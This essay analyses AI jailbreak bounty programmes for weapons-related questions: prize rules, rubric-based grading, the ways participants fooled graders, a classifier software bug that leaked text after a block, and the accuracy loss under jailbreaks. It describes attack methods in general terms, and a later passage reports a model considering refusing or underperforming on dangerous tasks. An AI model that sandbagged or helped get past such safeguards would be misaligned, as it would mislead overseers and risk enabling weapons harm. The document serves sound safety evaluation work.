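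Anthropic allows for this case in a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, published in July 2026. The scale's four factors are breadth, how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, however broad it is. Anthropic can raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique if a particular output is severe enough on its own. The scale doesn't apply to biology, but by the same reasoning, a jailbreak that released one crucial answer about a weapon would be more serious than one that released ten textbook answers.

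The argument for paying for universal jailbreaks applies least well to experts. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it defined its "High" level of biological capability by whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and a prize for universal jailbreaks suits that threat. A trained scientist may need few answers. They can also often recognise a wrong one, so the favourable figure of 0.99 for three tries is more realistic for them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had caught scientists using Claude for potentially dangerous research. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports the company's view that such users rarely ask for a weapon outright and instead seek small pieces of specialised help.

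Anthropic has said that the safeguards on its older models were meant mainly to keep novices from reproducing known biological weapons, because those models were far below the level needed to help with dangerous research. *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, on the Greek news site myportal.gr, quotes the company as saying it can't give the same assurance about its current models. The case for paying only for universal jailbreaks gets weaker as models become useful to experts.

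A sponsor worried about misuse by experts would learn more from a prize for a full and accurate answer to any one of a few very hard questions. The sponsor would choose the questions, so it need not face endless claims for narrow jailbreaks. The published terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties describe no such prize.

### What each winning rule encourages

The programmes differ in how many questions a participant has to get the model to answer, whether one technique has to work on all of them, and what they pay for partial success.

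| Programme | Main way to win | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 bounty | One jailbreak that answers all ten questions, up to $15,000 | Less for fewer questions |
| Anthropic, public demonstration (February 2025) | First to clear all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, $20,000 | $10,000 for the first to clear all eight by any means |
| HackAPrompt 2.0, CBRNE track (2025) | Any successful jailbreak, paid from a $15,000 pool | $20,000 for the shortest prompts, $15,000 for unusual ones |
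| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | First single prompt to answer all ten questions from a clean chat, $25,000 | $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten with several prompts; discretionary partial awards |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (September 2025) | The same, "without prompting moderation" | The same |
| Anthropic, continuing bounty (March 2026) | Each new universal jailbreak, up to $35,000 | Sliding scale for detail and accuracy |
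| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | First single prompt to answer all five questions from a clean chat without prompting moderation, $25,000 | Discretionary partial awards |

OpenAI's rules favour a prompt that anyone could reuse. A clean chat presumably means a new conversation, with no earlier messages to make the model more compliant, so the prompt has to work on its own. The condition OpenAI added for GPT-5 presumably excludes attacks that set off its moderation system. A novice could copy a prompt that meets both conditions and use it without anyone noticing, so it makes sense for OpenAI to offer the most for it.

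The same rules give participants little reason to try methods that write a different prompt for each question. Sharma and colleagues' definition allows such methods, and attackers can use them. OpenAI's $10,000 prize in 2025 partly offset this by rewarding participants who combined several jailbreaks, but OpenAI's April 2026 terms no longer list it. A team that uses several prompts to get every question answered can now receive only a discretionary award, even though people succeeded this way in the public demonstration of Anthropic's classifiers.

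Paying in full only for a complete set also affects when people report. Someone who has got the model to answer four of the five questions has no guaranteed payment, which is a reason to work on the fifth before reporting. If the system is live, the flaw stays unfixed in the meantime. OpenAI's public programme isn't an alternative, because it excludes jailbreaks. The promise of $25,000 to the first winner encourages anyone with a complete jailbreak to report it quickly, but it guaranteed nothing to a second person with a different technique. OpenAI's announcement of July 2026 offers $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" and doesn't specify whether only the first one counts.

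Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale that makes it worthwhile to report an incomplete one. In its 2024 bounty, the scale depended on how many questions a participant got the model to answer, which encouraged breadth. Its weak point was that an answer counted in full once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had no financial reason to seek more detail. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found more powerful attacks with stronger incentives. The current scale encourages depth by basing payment on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

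Gray Swan's contest for harmful outputs from a single message, which is not specific to weapons, requires a participant to succeed on at least three of six behaviours. Someone with a 50% chance on each behaviour would meet that threshold about 66% of the time, but would succeed on all six less than 2% of the time. The lower threshold finds many more moderately effective techniques than requiring all six would, which is useful to a developer who wants examples for training its safeguards. However, meeting it is much weaker evidence that a novice could get through a whole project.

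HackAPrompt's CBRNE track originally had no universality requirement. Learn Prompting put $15,000 into a pool for successful jailbreaks of any kind, which encouraged contestants to submit as many as they could, starting with the easiest. There were also $500 prizes for the shortest prompts, and Yanni explained that a contestant could take one from its holder by submitting a shorter prompt. That rule encourages people to shorten known jailbreaks. A shortened prompt is easy to copy and may show which words matter, but it needn't be any broader than the original. The prizes for the funniest and strangest entries rewarded variety, which helps a developer that has already seen the common tricks, but a funny jailbreak may reveal nothing dangerous.

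On 12 June 2025, shortly before the track was due to close, the organisers added four harder challenges and extended the deadline to 19 June. Learn Prompting's *4 New CBRNE Challenges + a $65,000 Prize Pool* describes three of them as universal challenges, which required one template that worked for a variety of harmful requests. Such a template is close to what OpenAI asks for, because the user only has to insert a new question.

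The fourth was a bonus round of 18 tasks, in which a win counted for less as more people achieved it. Hacking contests often score this way. CTFtime (2026), a calendar of such contests, lists one in San Francisco where a team's score can fall when other teams solve a problem it has already solved. Learn Prompting's announcement gives no formula, but if solvers shared a task's value equally, the task would be worth 100 times as much to a sole solver as to each of 100 solvers. Contestants therefore had a reason to work on the requests that the safeguards blocked best, which payment per success had encouraged them to skip. They could use a different technique for each task, so a high score showed persistence and range more than universality. They also had a reason to keep their techniques secret, since sharing them could lower the value of their own wins.

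## How a reply is graded

All of these rules depend on deciding whether each reply gives away enough to count as an answer. Anthropic is the only sponsor that has published its method in detail. Its graders measure how much of an unguarded model's answer the participant got out of the guarded one, rather than how dangerous the reply is in absolute terms.

### From an unguarded answer to a score

Anthropic's researchers put each forbidden question to an unguarded model and collect five answers. A language model lists the key points of each answer by topic, usually 8 to 18 topics per answer. It then merges the five lists into a rubric, a list of the points a full answer would contain, keeping mainly those that most of the answers share. It leaves out words from the question, so that a reply gets no credit for repeating them, and generally leaves out common knowledge and safety advice. Each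 topic is worth one point, however often a reply mentions it, and synonyms count.

Even an unguarded answer rarely gets full marks, because the five unguarded answers differ. According to Sharma and colleagues, most cover about two-thirds of the topics in the merged rubric. The researchers therefore compare the score of a participant's reply with the unguarded answers' average score rather than the maximum.

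A reply may arrive in French or in a cipher, because disguising the output can get it past a classifier. Before grading, one model reads the participant's prompt and writes instructions for undoing any disguise. Another model follows them to turn the reply into plain English, and is instructed not to add, correct or summarise anything. A grading model then marks each rubric topic present or absent and adds up the points. In the 2024 bounty, a reply passed if it scored at least half the unguarded average, rounded up to a whole point.

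HackerOne's staff ran this procedure with Claude as the grader. Of the 113 reports, 28 were excluded: 17 were not applicable, nine targeted the wrong subject and two were replaced by resubmissions. Participants learned which replies had passed, but not the scores, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once. When at least two replies in a report reached the pass mark, Anthropic retrieved the original exchanges from its own records and graded them again, so nobody could win by editing a transcript.

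### Where the pass mark sits

Suppose the restaurant chain runs a contest with eight questions, each asking for the recipe of a different bread. The rubric for the white loaf has 12 points: the type of flour, the ratio of water to flour, the amount of yeast, the amount of salt, the kneading time, the length of the first rise, its temperature, the shaping, the length of the second rise, the oven temperature, the baking time and a test for whether the loaf is done. To keep the sums simple, assume that the other breads have 12-point rubrics too and that an unguarded chatbot averages 10 points on every one. Half of that is 5. One contestant's technique produces these replies:

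| Bread | Score out of 12 | Pass mark 3 (a quarter) | Pass mark 5 (half) | Pass mark 8 (three-quarters) | Pass mark 10 (full match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White loaf | 11 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Rye | 9 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Baguette | 8 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Focaccia | 7 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Pitta | 6 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Brioche | 6 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
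| Sourdough | 5 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Bagel | 4 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Replies that pass | | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

In Anthropic's later campaigns, which also set eight questions, Cunningham and colleagues counted a technique as a universal jailbreak if all eight replies earned at least half marks, and as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five did. The bread contestant's technique would be a high-risk vulnerability, because seven replies pass and the bagel reply falls one point short. With a pass mark of 4, all eight would pass and the technique would be a universal jailbreak. With a pass mark of 7, only four would pass and it would be neither.

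Anthropic has used all four of the marks in the table. A reply passes at half and earns a "strong pass" at three-quarters. In the later campaigns, each strong pass raised the reward by 5%. Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter criterion, a full match, to the reports from the 2024 bounty. Nine reports had answered more than six of the ten questions at the half mark, but none did at the full mark. In automated tests of a different classifier, a reply had to reach the quarter mark, with a minimum of two topics, and pass a further check.

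Headline results don't always make clear which mark they use. Cunningham and colleagues write in their abstract that no attack on their final system drew answers to all eight questions "comparable in detail" to an undefended model's. That sounds like the full match, but they report a more reassuring result in their results section: nobody got even half the detail on all eight.

A pass mark also gives no credit for points above it. The eight bread replies total 56 points, compared with 80 for the unguarded chatbot. Eight replies with exactly 5 points each would total only 40, yet they would count as a universal jailbreak and the 56-point set would not. This rule makes sense if a baker needs help with every bread, but a baker with half a recipe for each of eight breads may not be able to make any of them.

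Requiring every reply to pass also makes the verdict sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly fails 5% of good replies, a technique that deserves eight passes will get all eight only 66% of the time (0.95⁸), but it will get more than five about 99% of the time. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is therefore more reliable, and Cunningham and colleagues sensibly use it as their main basis for comparing safeguards.

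The amount of information a reply needs to pass also varies, because the passing mark is half the unguarded chatbot's average score. If that chatbot gives little information about rye bread and averages only 4 points, a reply with 2 points passes. The mark is higher for a newer model that gives more information. Two campaigns can therefore report the same number of passes even though participants extracted far more information in one of them.

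### How the grading goes wrong

Participants in the 2024 bounty seem to have found the grader easier to beat than the classifiers. The two main strategies that Sharma and colleagues identified in the most severe reports were asking about a harmless subject related to the forbidden one and making the model write at great length. A bread contestant who can't get the brioche recipe could ask for a long lecture on sweet doughs in general. The reply might score 6 points for mentioning flour, yeast, kneading and oven temperatures, though nobody could bake the restaurant's brioche from it. When the researchers read high-scoring replies themselves, they found that many lacked the context a person would need to act on them. One reply had scored 8 out of 12 even though they judged it less useful than an unguarded model's.

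They also ran a sample of the participants' prompts through a model without safeguards, and only about 16% produced a passing reply. They say this was probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

False passes can weaken a company's evidence that its safeguards held, even though they inflate the number of successful attacks. The finding that no report passed on all ten questions still stands. But participants spent some of their time trying to satisfy the grader instead of extracting useful answers, so the total hours of red-teaming overstate how hard they tested the safeguards.

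A further check, which the bounty did not use, could have caught some of these replies. In the later automated tests, Sharma and colleagues used a model to judge, from the question, the reply and the rubric score, whether the reply answered the question. They found that separating this judgment from the counting of points reduced the number of harmless replies marked as harmful.

The format of a reply can mislead a grader too. Anthropic instructs the grading model to disregard any text in a reply that asks for a high score, and to count points buried in irrelevant text. The model must also credit a topic if its keywords appear in a reply that makes little sense as a whole, and only note the incoherence. These instructions make it hard to hide a real answer from the grader, but also lead to more false passes.

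If the grading model decodes a cipher incorrectly, a real answer may score nothing, and if it fills in gaps as it decodes, a poor answer may pass. Anthropic asked participants to send their own plain-English versions along with the originals. This helps real answers get credit, but participants have money at stake and could improve the text as they translate it, which is another reason to check the original exchange.

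The rubric can also omit a valid alternative, because it records how the unguarded model usually answers. If all five sample recipes involve kneading, the rubric will have a point for the kneading time. A no-knead loaf, which rises slowly overnight, would lose that point and probably those for the length and temperature of the rise. The instructions make such omissions more likely, since they favour the most commonly recommended option and almost always exclude points found in only one of the five answers. With a pass mark of half, the no-knead recipe could lose four points and still pass with 8, but it would fail if a full match were required. A mistake that the unguarded model makes consistently can also become a point in the rubric.

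All points count equally, although some matter far more than others. A white-loaf recipe that omits only the yeast scores 11, the same as one that omits only the test for doneness, although the first makes a dense, unrisen loaf and the second still makes bread. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that harmless knowledge was difficult to separate from information someone could act on in their grading, which may have caused errors in both directions.

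### A universal jailbreak caused by a software error

One report in the 2024 bounty at first appeared to show a universal jailbreak. The output classifier reads a reply as the model writes it, and the system is supposed to stop the reply as soon as the classifier flags it. An error in the software around the classifier let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 English words, after the flag. Sharma and colleagues attributed the result to this error and did not count it as a universal jailbreak.

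The argument for leaving the report out is that the researchers wanted to know whether a classifier can recognise forbidden content, and in this case it did. An engineer can also fix such an error permanently, like an ordinary software bug. Another company could use the same classifier without the error, so counting the report would mislead that company about the classifier's weaknesses.

The argument for counting it is that an attacker doesn't care which component failed. The participant was given a list of questions and a guarded system to attack, and got answers. A hundred words can hold most of the quantities and temperatures in a bread recipe, and someone who kept asking might have collected the rest in pieces. Cunningham and colleagues came close to this view after running more campaigns, writing that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks and treating reliable infrastructure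 as a security requirement.

Whether the report should count depends on the claim being tested. It is weak evidence against the classifier, but it is evidence against the system people would use. Sharma and colleagues disclose the error in a footnote, so readers can decide for themselves. In their abstract, however, they claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak against a classifier-guarded model. That claim is about the system, so the report should arguably count against it. In either case, the company should pay whoever finds an error like this, because it needs to know about it.

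Anthropic's current terms don't make clear how it would treat such a report today. The bounty covers jailbreaks of the Constitutional Classifiers, while technical vulnerabilities such as misconfigurations go to a separate reporting channel. A technical fault that lets text leak out after a block has the same effect as a jailbreak, so the report could fall under either.

### Other judges, human and automated

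HackAPrompt also relied on AI judges. *Advanced multimodal and multimodel Prompt Hacking* (Repossi, 2025), written by a member of the team that finished fourth out of 50, describes three of them. They scored how fully a reply covered the request, how detailed it was and how accessible it was. The rules banned parroting, which presumably means contestants couldn't win by getting the model to repeat text they had supplied.

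HackAPrompt's accessibility criterion is useful, and Anthropic's published rubrics lack one. Under those rubrics, a bread recipe written entirely in bakers' jargon could earn 11 points even if a beginner couldn't follow it. But accuracy isn't among HackAPrompt's three criteria, so a clear, detailed answer could score well even if it was wrong. Anthropic's rubrics partly guard against this, because an invented oven temperature wouldn't match the expected one.

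Learn Prompting's June 2025 announcement of the harder challenges describes no way to appeal a verdict. Contestants who disagreed with the judges could presumably only change the prompt and try again, which teaches them what the judges like. Anthropic let participants resubmit in 2024 but did not give them an independent review, and its current terms leave the decision to its "sole criteria and discretion". An appeal matters most when a large prize depends on a single reply, as it would for the bread contestant who missed one point on the bagels.

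CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* describes a contest at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, in which a panel of judges assessed reports of flaws in OLMo, a language model less advanced than GPT-4. The contest was not about weapons. Competitors could submit reports through a web page or through Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Safety Institute that let them run tests automatically.

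Human judges who know how to bake would notice that a lecture on sweet doughs isn't a brioche recipe, and they could give credit for a no-knead loaf that the rubric's author hadn't thought of. But judges with comparable knowledge of weapons are rare, and each one is another person who reads the replies. Grading by hand also takes time, since Anthropic's 85 remaining reports could have contained as many as 850 replies, not counting resubmissions. An AI grader can apply the same rubric to all of them quickly, but when Claude grades Claude's answers, it may share the blind spots of the model that wrote them.

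Ideally, an AI grader would probably sort the reports and experts would read every reply on which a large payment depends. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers read high-scoring replies, but the company based payment on the automated score.

OpenAI discloses much less about its judging. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) asked for a "true universal jailbreak", and *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) asked for one that defeats a "predefined biosafety challenge". Neither announcement defines a successful answer or states how much detail one needs, whether people or models judge it, or whether an entrant can contest the result. OpenAI's prize may be harder to win than Anthropic's if an answer needs as much detail as an unguarded model would give, and much easier if a general answer is enough. In the bread contest, that choice would determine whether there was one pass or eight.

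If OpenAI uses rubrics, it has good reason to keep them secret. A rubric lists the points in a full answer, so publishing it would reveal part of that answer and help people write replies tailored to the grader. Anthropic shares rubrics with its participants, but those that Cunningham and colleagues describe sharing were for questions they had since replaced. They found that these samples improved the quality of the reports. Neither reason for secrecy applies to the pass mark or the kind of judge, which a sponsor could publish without revealing anything about weapons.

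### Why Cisco's 88% is a different measurement

The networking company Cisco published much higher success rates in May 2026. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models with 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns of a conversation. The attack success rate ranged from about 8% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88% against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, the rate against Grok 4.1 Fast was 43%.

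The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* gave the range of 8% to 88%, but the 88% is a rate for all the subjects in Cisco's study, including murder, illegal logging and branded content. In most categories Cisco made only five attacks on each model, too few for a reliable rate on any one subject. The story also credits The Wall Street Journal with reporting that Cisco's researchers obtained information on biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, which may well be true.

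Cisco also uses a different criterion for success, marking each attack yes or no for whether it achieved the attacker's objective, as Cisco's testing process defined it. Conley and Chang counted these marks without regrading the replies, and they warn against treating the result as "an absolute ground-truth harm rate". They don't describe a comparison with an unguarded model, so a yes doesn't show how much of a full answer the attacker received. They also describe their results as the behaviour of base models, not of finished products with content filters, whereas the bounties test the filters.

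Cisco's percentage is also a share of attacks, while a bounty looks for one technique that works across a set of questions. In the campaign against Anthropic's most recent published system, participants made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, a rate of roughly 0.0005%. The gap between that rate and Cisco's 88% doesn't measure a difference in safety, because the two figures count different things. A restaurant chatbot that names the flour whenever a customer insists could fail every attack on a yes-or-no test without revealing enough of any bread recipe to meet a bounty's standard. A chatbot that resists 9,999 prompts and then gives all eight recipes in response to the next one fails only 0.01% of the time, but its owner has to pay the top prize.

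## Whether an answer is accurate

A reply can contain every detail a rubric lists and still be wrong. A bread recipe, for example, can give each quantity to the gram but call for ten times too much salt. Anyone can see that the recipe is detailed, but a grader has to know how much salt bread needs to judge whether it is accurate.

A grader can't judge an answer's accuracy by its confident tone. Before the June 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, chemists tested a version without safeguards. They found that it gave figures with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, they could tell the difference only by deriving each figure again. The model also gave inconsistent estimates when they repeated a question. Biologists reported invented citations and data, although Anthropic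 expects that better prompting and tools could reduce these.

Anthropic's continuing bounty pays partly for accuracy, but its public terms don't explain how the graders establish it.

### Errors in the answer key

Anthropic's published rubrics are based on an unguarded model's answers, so they can repeat that model's mistakes. If a rubric for a bread recipe is right on 80% of its points and the guarded chatbot reproduces every point, the grader gives full marks to a recipe that is wrong on a fifth of them. The chatbot would lose a point for correcting one of the mistakes. When both models share the same training, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

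Answer keys based on human sources contain errors too. In 2025, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and it scored 91.4%, below an earlier model's 95.4%. OpenAI reports that when staff looked into the difference, they found cases where the agent had researched a question more thoroughly and exposed possible flaws in the key, such as where Wikipedia may be inaccurate. Anyone could look up the answers to these trivia questions. Mistakes in a weapons key would probably take longer to find, because so few people are allowed to read it.

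A key can also reward the wrong thing. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology task, down from its predecessor's 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric rewards, and doesn't believe the newer model is less capable.

### Why experiments and experts can't settle it

The direct way to test a weapons answer would be to make the weapon, but nobody should do that, and the biological and chemical weapons conventions forbid it. A single failed attempt would also prove little, since accurate instructions can fail when the person following them lacks skill. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test the biological designs Mythos 5 produced and so could not directly assess whether they would work.

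The closest safe substitute is a related harmless problem that a laboratory has already solved. The company Dyno Therapeutics had measured which modified versions of a harmless virus, used to deliver gene therapies, assembled correctly. It had not published the results, so no model could have memorised them. Anthropic asked its models to predict the outcomes, and Mythos 5 had the highest median score of the models tested. The answer key came from laboratory results, which makes it much better than a rubric written by a model. But Anthropic treats success on this task as only an early indicator, because designing a whole virus involves many other properties.

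That leaves experts to judge the answers to the weapons questions themselves. They can catch errors that an automatic grader would miss, but few experts cover any one subject, and they make mistakes. On a virology test that Anthropic uses, experts averaged 22% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. When an expert and the model disagree on questions like those, the model is more often right. A sponsor therefore can't assume that one expert will judge an answer correctly, although a judge with time to look things up should do better than someone taking a test, and spotting a bad answer is easier than writing a good one.

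Experts' verdicts may also depend on whose work they are judging. Specialists who guided Mythos 5 in developing attack scenarios rated the results themselves and found them largely feasible. In a separate trial with five teams, stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan. These were different plans, so the findings don't contradict each other, but self-grading is a reason for caution. A sponsor could ask two experts to grade each reply independently and bring in a third when they differ, though more people would then see the reply.

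Companies rely on the same kind of judgement when they decide how dangerous a model is. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's conclusion about novel chemical and biological weapons depended mostly on how the model performed in red-teaming by people.

### Why a correct key is dangerous to keep

If a sponsor had experts correct its rubrics, it would own a short, verified document on the subjects it wants to keep from attackers. A thief who stole it would not have to check whether it was right, as they would with a jailbroken reply. The safest rubric to keep is therefore the least useful for checking accuracy. The sponsor can limit the damage from a theft by giving each expert only one question and storing the parts separately, but someone still has to combine the results to award a prize.

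Telling contestants whether they passed is also hazardous. The novice with the ten-step wedding cake had about a 75% chance of success when choosing the most common of three answers at each step, and a 99% chance when able to recognise a right one. The novice could recognise right answers by using the verdicts of a grader that reliably separates them from wrong ones, but would learn less from a grader that only measures detail, because a pass wouldn't confirm that the answer is true. More accurate grading therefore makes a bounty's feedback more dangerous. Sponsors could withhold verdicts until the contest closes, or report only a total, but participants would then find it harder to improve their attacks.

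### Nuclear answers and classified information

For nuclear weapons, the law adds another obstacle. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about their design and manufacture as secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has released it. A company can't lawfully keep such information in an answer key without the government's authorisation. Arguably, even a rubric written by an unguarded model could become classified if the model correctly worked out a secret detail.

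In the December 2024 system card for its o1 model, OpenAI said it had used no classified information in its nuclear evaluations of the model and so could not properly assess some steps of weapons development. It said a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy.

Anthropic was already working with that department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear arsenal. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. After a year of such tests, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It had written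 the list at a classification level it could share with the company.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it without giving users' conversations to the government, the company generated artificial prompts, some harmful and some benign, from examples the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. The agency checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

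Those figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, since missing 5.2% of them produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%, which would be far too high for a service where almost nobody asks about nuclear weapons with bad intentions. In real traffic the classifier did raise false alarms, for example when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A further step that summarised several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless.

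The collaboration shows how a company can build a safeguard without holding the secrets behind it. But the agency was checking whether conversations were worrying, and confirming that a question touches on a sensitive subject reveals little. Whether an answer is correct is much harder to share, because confirming that a particular figure is right reveals it.

If the National Nuclear Security Administration graded the answers in a nuclear bounty, its verdicts would reveal which answers were accurate, even if it never explained them. A contestant who was refused payment for one answer and then paid for a different one would learn that the second was correct.

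It would be safer to pay for getting past the safeguards on questions the NNSA considers worrying, whether or not the replies are correct. The agency could then judge their accuracy in private and tell the company only how urgent the fix is. Such a bounty would need a classifier that blocks replies. In August 2025 Anthropic's nuclear classifier was still an experimental addition that monitored a portion of traffic.

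The alternative is to have people with security clearances attack a model and check its answers in a classified setting. The Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* describes frontier models running on a classified supercomputer, which could provide such a setting. This would be government red-teaming, though, rather than a bounty open to outsiders.

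### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may get a question wrong that it would answer correctly without safeguards. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this loss of accuracy in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They avoided the need for a weapons answer key by using harmless questions with known answers, such as school maths problems. They made models refuse these questions, either by instruction or by further training, then jailbroke the models and marked the answers.

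They define the tax as

(B − J) / B

where B is the share of questions the original model gets right and J is the share it gets right after the jailbreak, counting only questions it doesn't refuse. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, originally solved about 94% of the school maths problems. After the most damaging technique in one experiment it solved about 8% of those it answered, a tax of 91%.

Other techniques barely reduced that model's accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a technique got an answer and how good the answers were, so a high success rate doesn't show that the answers are accurate. They also tested techniques against the real safety training of Claude 3.5 Haiku by rewording maths problems around subjects such as bombs, as in "1 bomb + 1 bomb". Some techniques got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

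Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Random guessing would score about 25%. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knew about 66% of the answers without an attack, 32% under the milder attack and 10% under the harsher one.

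Anthropic's researchers later repeated the exercise on a larger scale. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, some of them from Anthropic's own bounty, to five Claude models and measured their accuracy on five tests of biology and general science. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed its maximum thinking time.

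| Test | Model | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues, school maths | Llama 3.1 70B | Almost none to 91%, depending on the jailbreak |
| Nikolić and colleagues, reworded maths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Up to 26% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, graduate science | Claude Opus 4 | 34% and 56% |
| Zhu and colleagues, five science tests | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% on average |
| Zhu and colleagues, five science tests | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% on average |

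The two larger studies disagree about whether the tax is lower for better models. Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the tax stayed high for most techniques, but these models may have been too similar to show a difference. The largest scored 83% on the biology questions before any jailbreak, and the middle one scored 79%. Zhu and colleagues tested newer models and found that the tax shrank as models improved, with weaker models often failing to understand the disguised questions that stronger ones could understand. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. I would give their result more weight for current models, both because they tested newer ones and because the result is inconvenient for Anthropic.

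The technique the researchers consider strongest reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. It also got past Anthropic's classifier on at least 92% of a small set of harmful biology prompts. So the attackers a developer should worry about most may get answers nearly as accurate as the model gives without a jailbreak.

A small tax can still matter to a novice. If an unguarded chatbot gets each step of the wedding cake right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten steps are right is about 60%. A 2% tax on each answer would cut that to about 49%, a 7.7% tax to about 27%, and a 33.1% tax to about 1%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the novice can't correct them.

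### From science questions to weapons questions

A low jailbreak tax on harmless science questions shows that the jailbreak leaves most of a model's ability intact, but not how good the model was at weapons questions to begin with. An 8% tax leaves about 55% accuracy if the unguarded model answers 60% of weapons questions correctly, but only about 18% if it answers 20% correctly.

The tax may also differ between subjects. Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which demands the most reasoning of their five tests, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. They call the link with reasoning suggestive, because they had only five tests, which also differed in other ways. In preliminary experiments on a longer task that a model carried out as an agent, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals had an average loss of 40%. A weapons project is more like the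 long task than a quiz.

Multiple-choice questions overstate how accurately a model would answer a bounty participant's open questions, because the right answer is always among the options. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of phrasing each request and reported the best score for each jailbreak and test. They could pick the best because they had the correct answers, which a novice asking about a weapon would not have.

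A model may also behave differently when a question is harmful. Anthropic noticed that even the version of Mythos 5 without safeguards considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of dangerous biology tasks, though it didn't think this changed its conclusions. A model could deliberately give poor answers about weapons and still answer exam questions about cell biology well, so its exam score would not reveal the problem.

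Science scores are therefore reasonable for comparing jailbreaks, but they are a poor way to tell whether a particular answer is accurate. A sponsor could test every winning technique on a few hundred harmless questions and pay more for those that don't reduce the model's accuracy, so techniques that impair its reasoning would earn less. The test wouldn't need an answer key containing hazardous information.

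### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

All of these difficulties came up in public in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and soon afterwards a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that the model had produced useful information on chemistry and explosives, among other subjects, and posted screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said that the post showed someone getting past the model's conversational refusals, and that the separate classifiers guarding against the worst dangers had not been bypassed.

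It is hard to tell which model wrote a given output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the weaker Opus 4.8 answered most biology and chemistry requests in place of Fable 5, and that users were notified each time. Someone could therefore post, in good faith, a chemistry answer that Opus 4.8 wrote during a Fable 5 session. The output could also have come from an unrelated model or been fabricated. Anthropic's reported reply doesn't distinguish between these cases, which would have very different implications for Pliny's honesty and for the safety of Opus 4.8.

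To prove the claim, Pliny would have had to show that Fable 5 wrote the replies, that its safeguards were meant to block them, and that they were correct. Screenshots can't do this. For requests through Anthropic's API, the response record would have shown any switch to another model, but a person can edit a copy of that record too. An expert would have had to check the full text to confirm that it was accurate. Publishing that text to convince everyone else would have been irresponsible if the claim was true.

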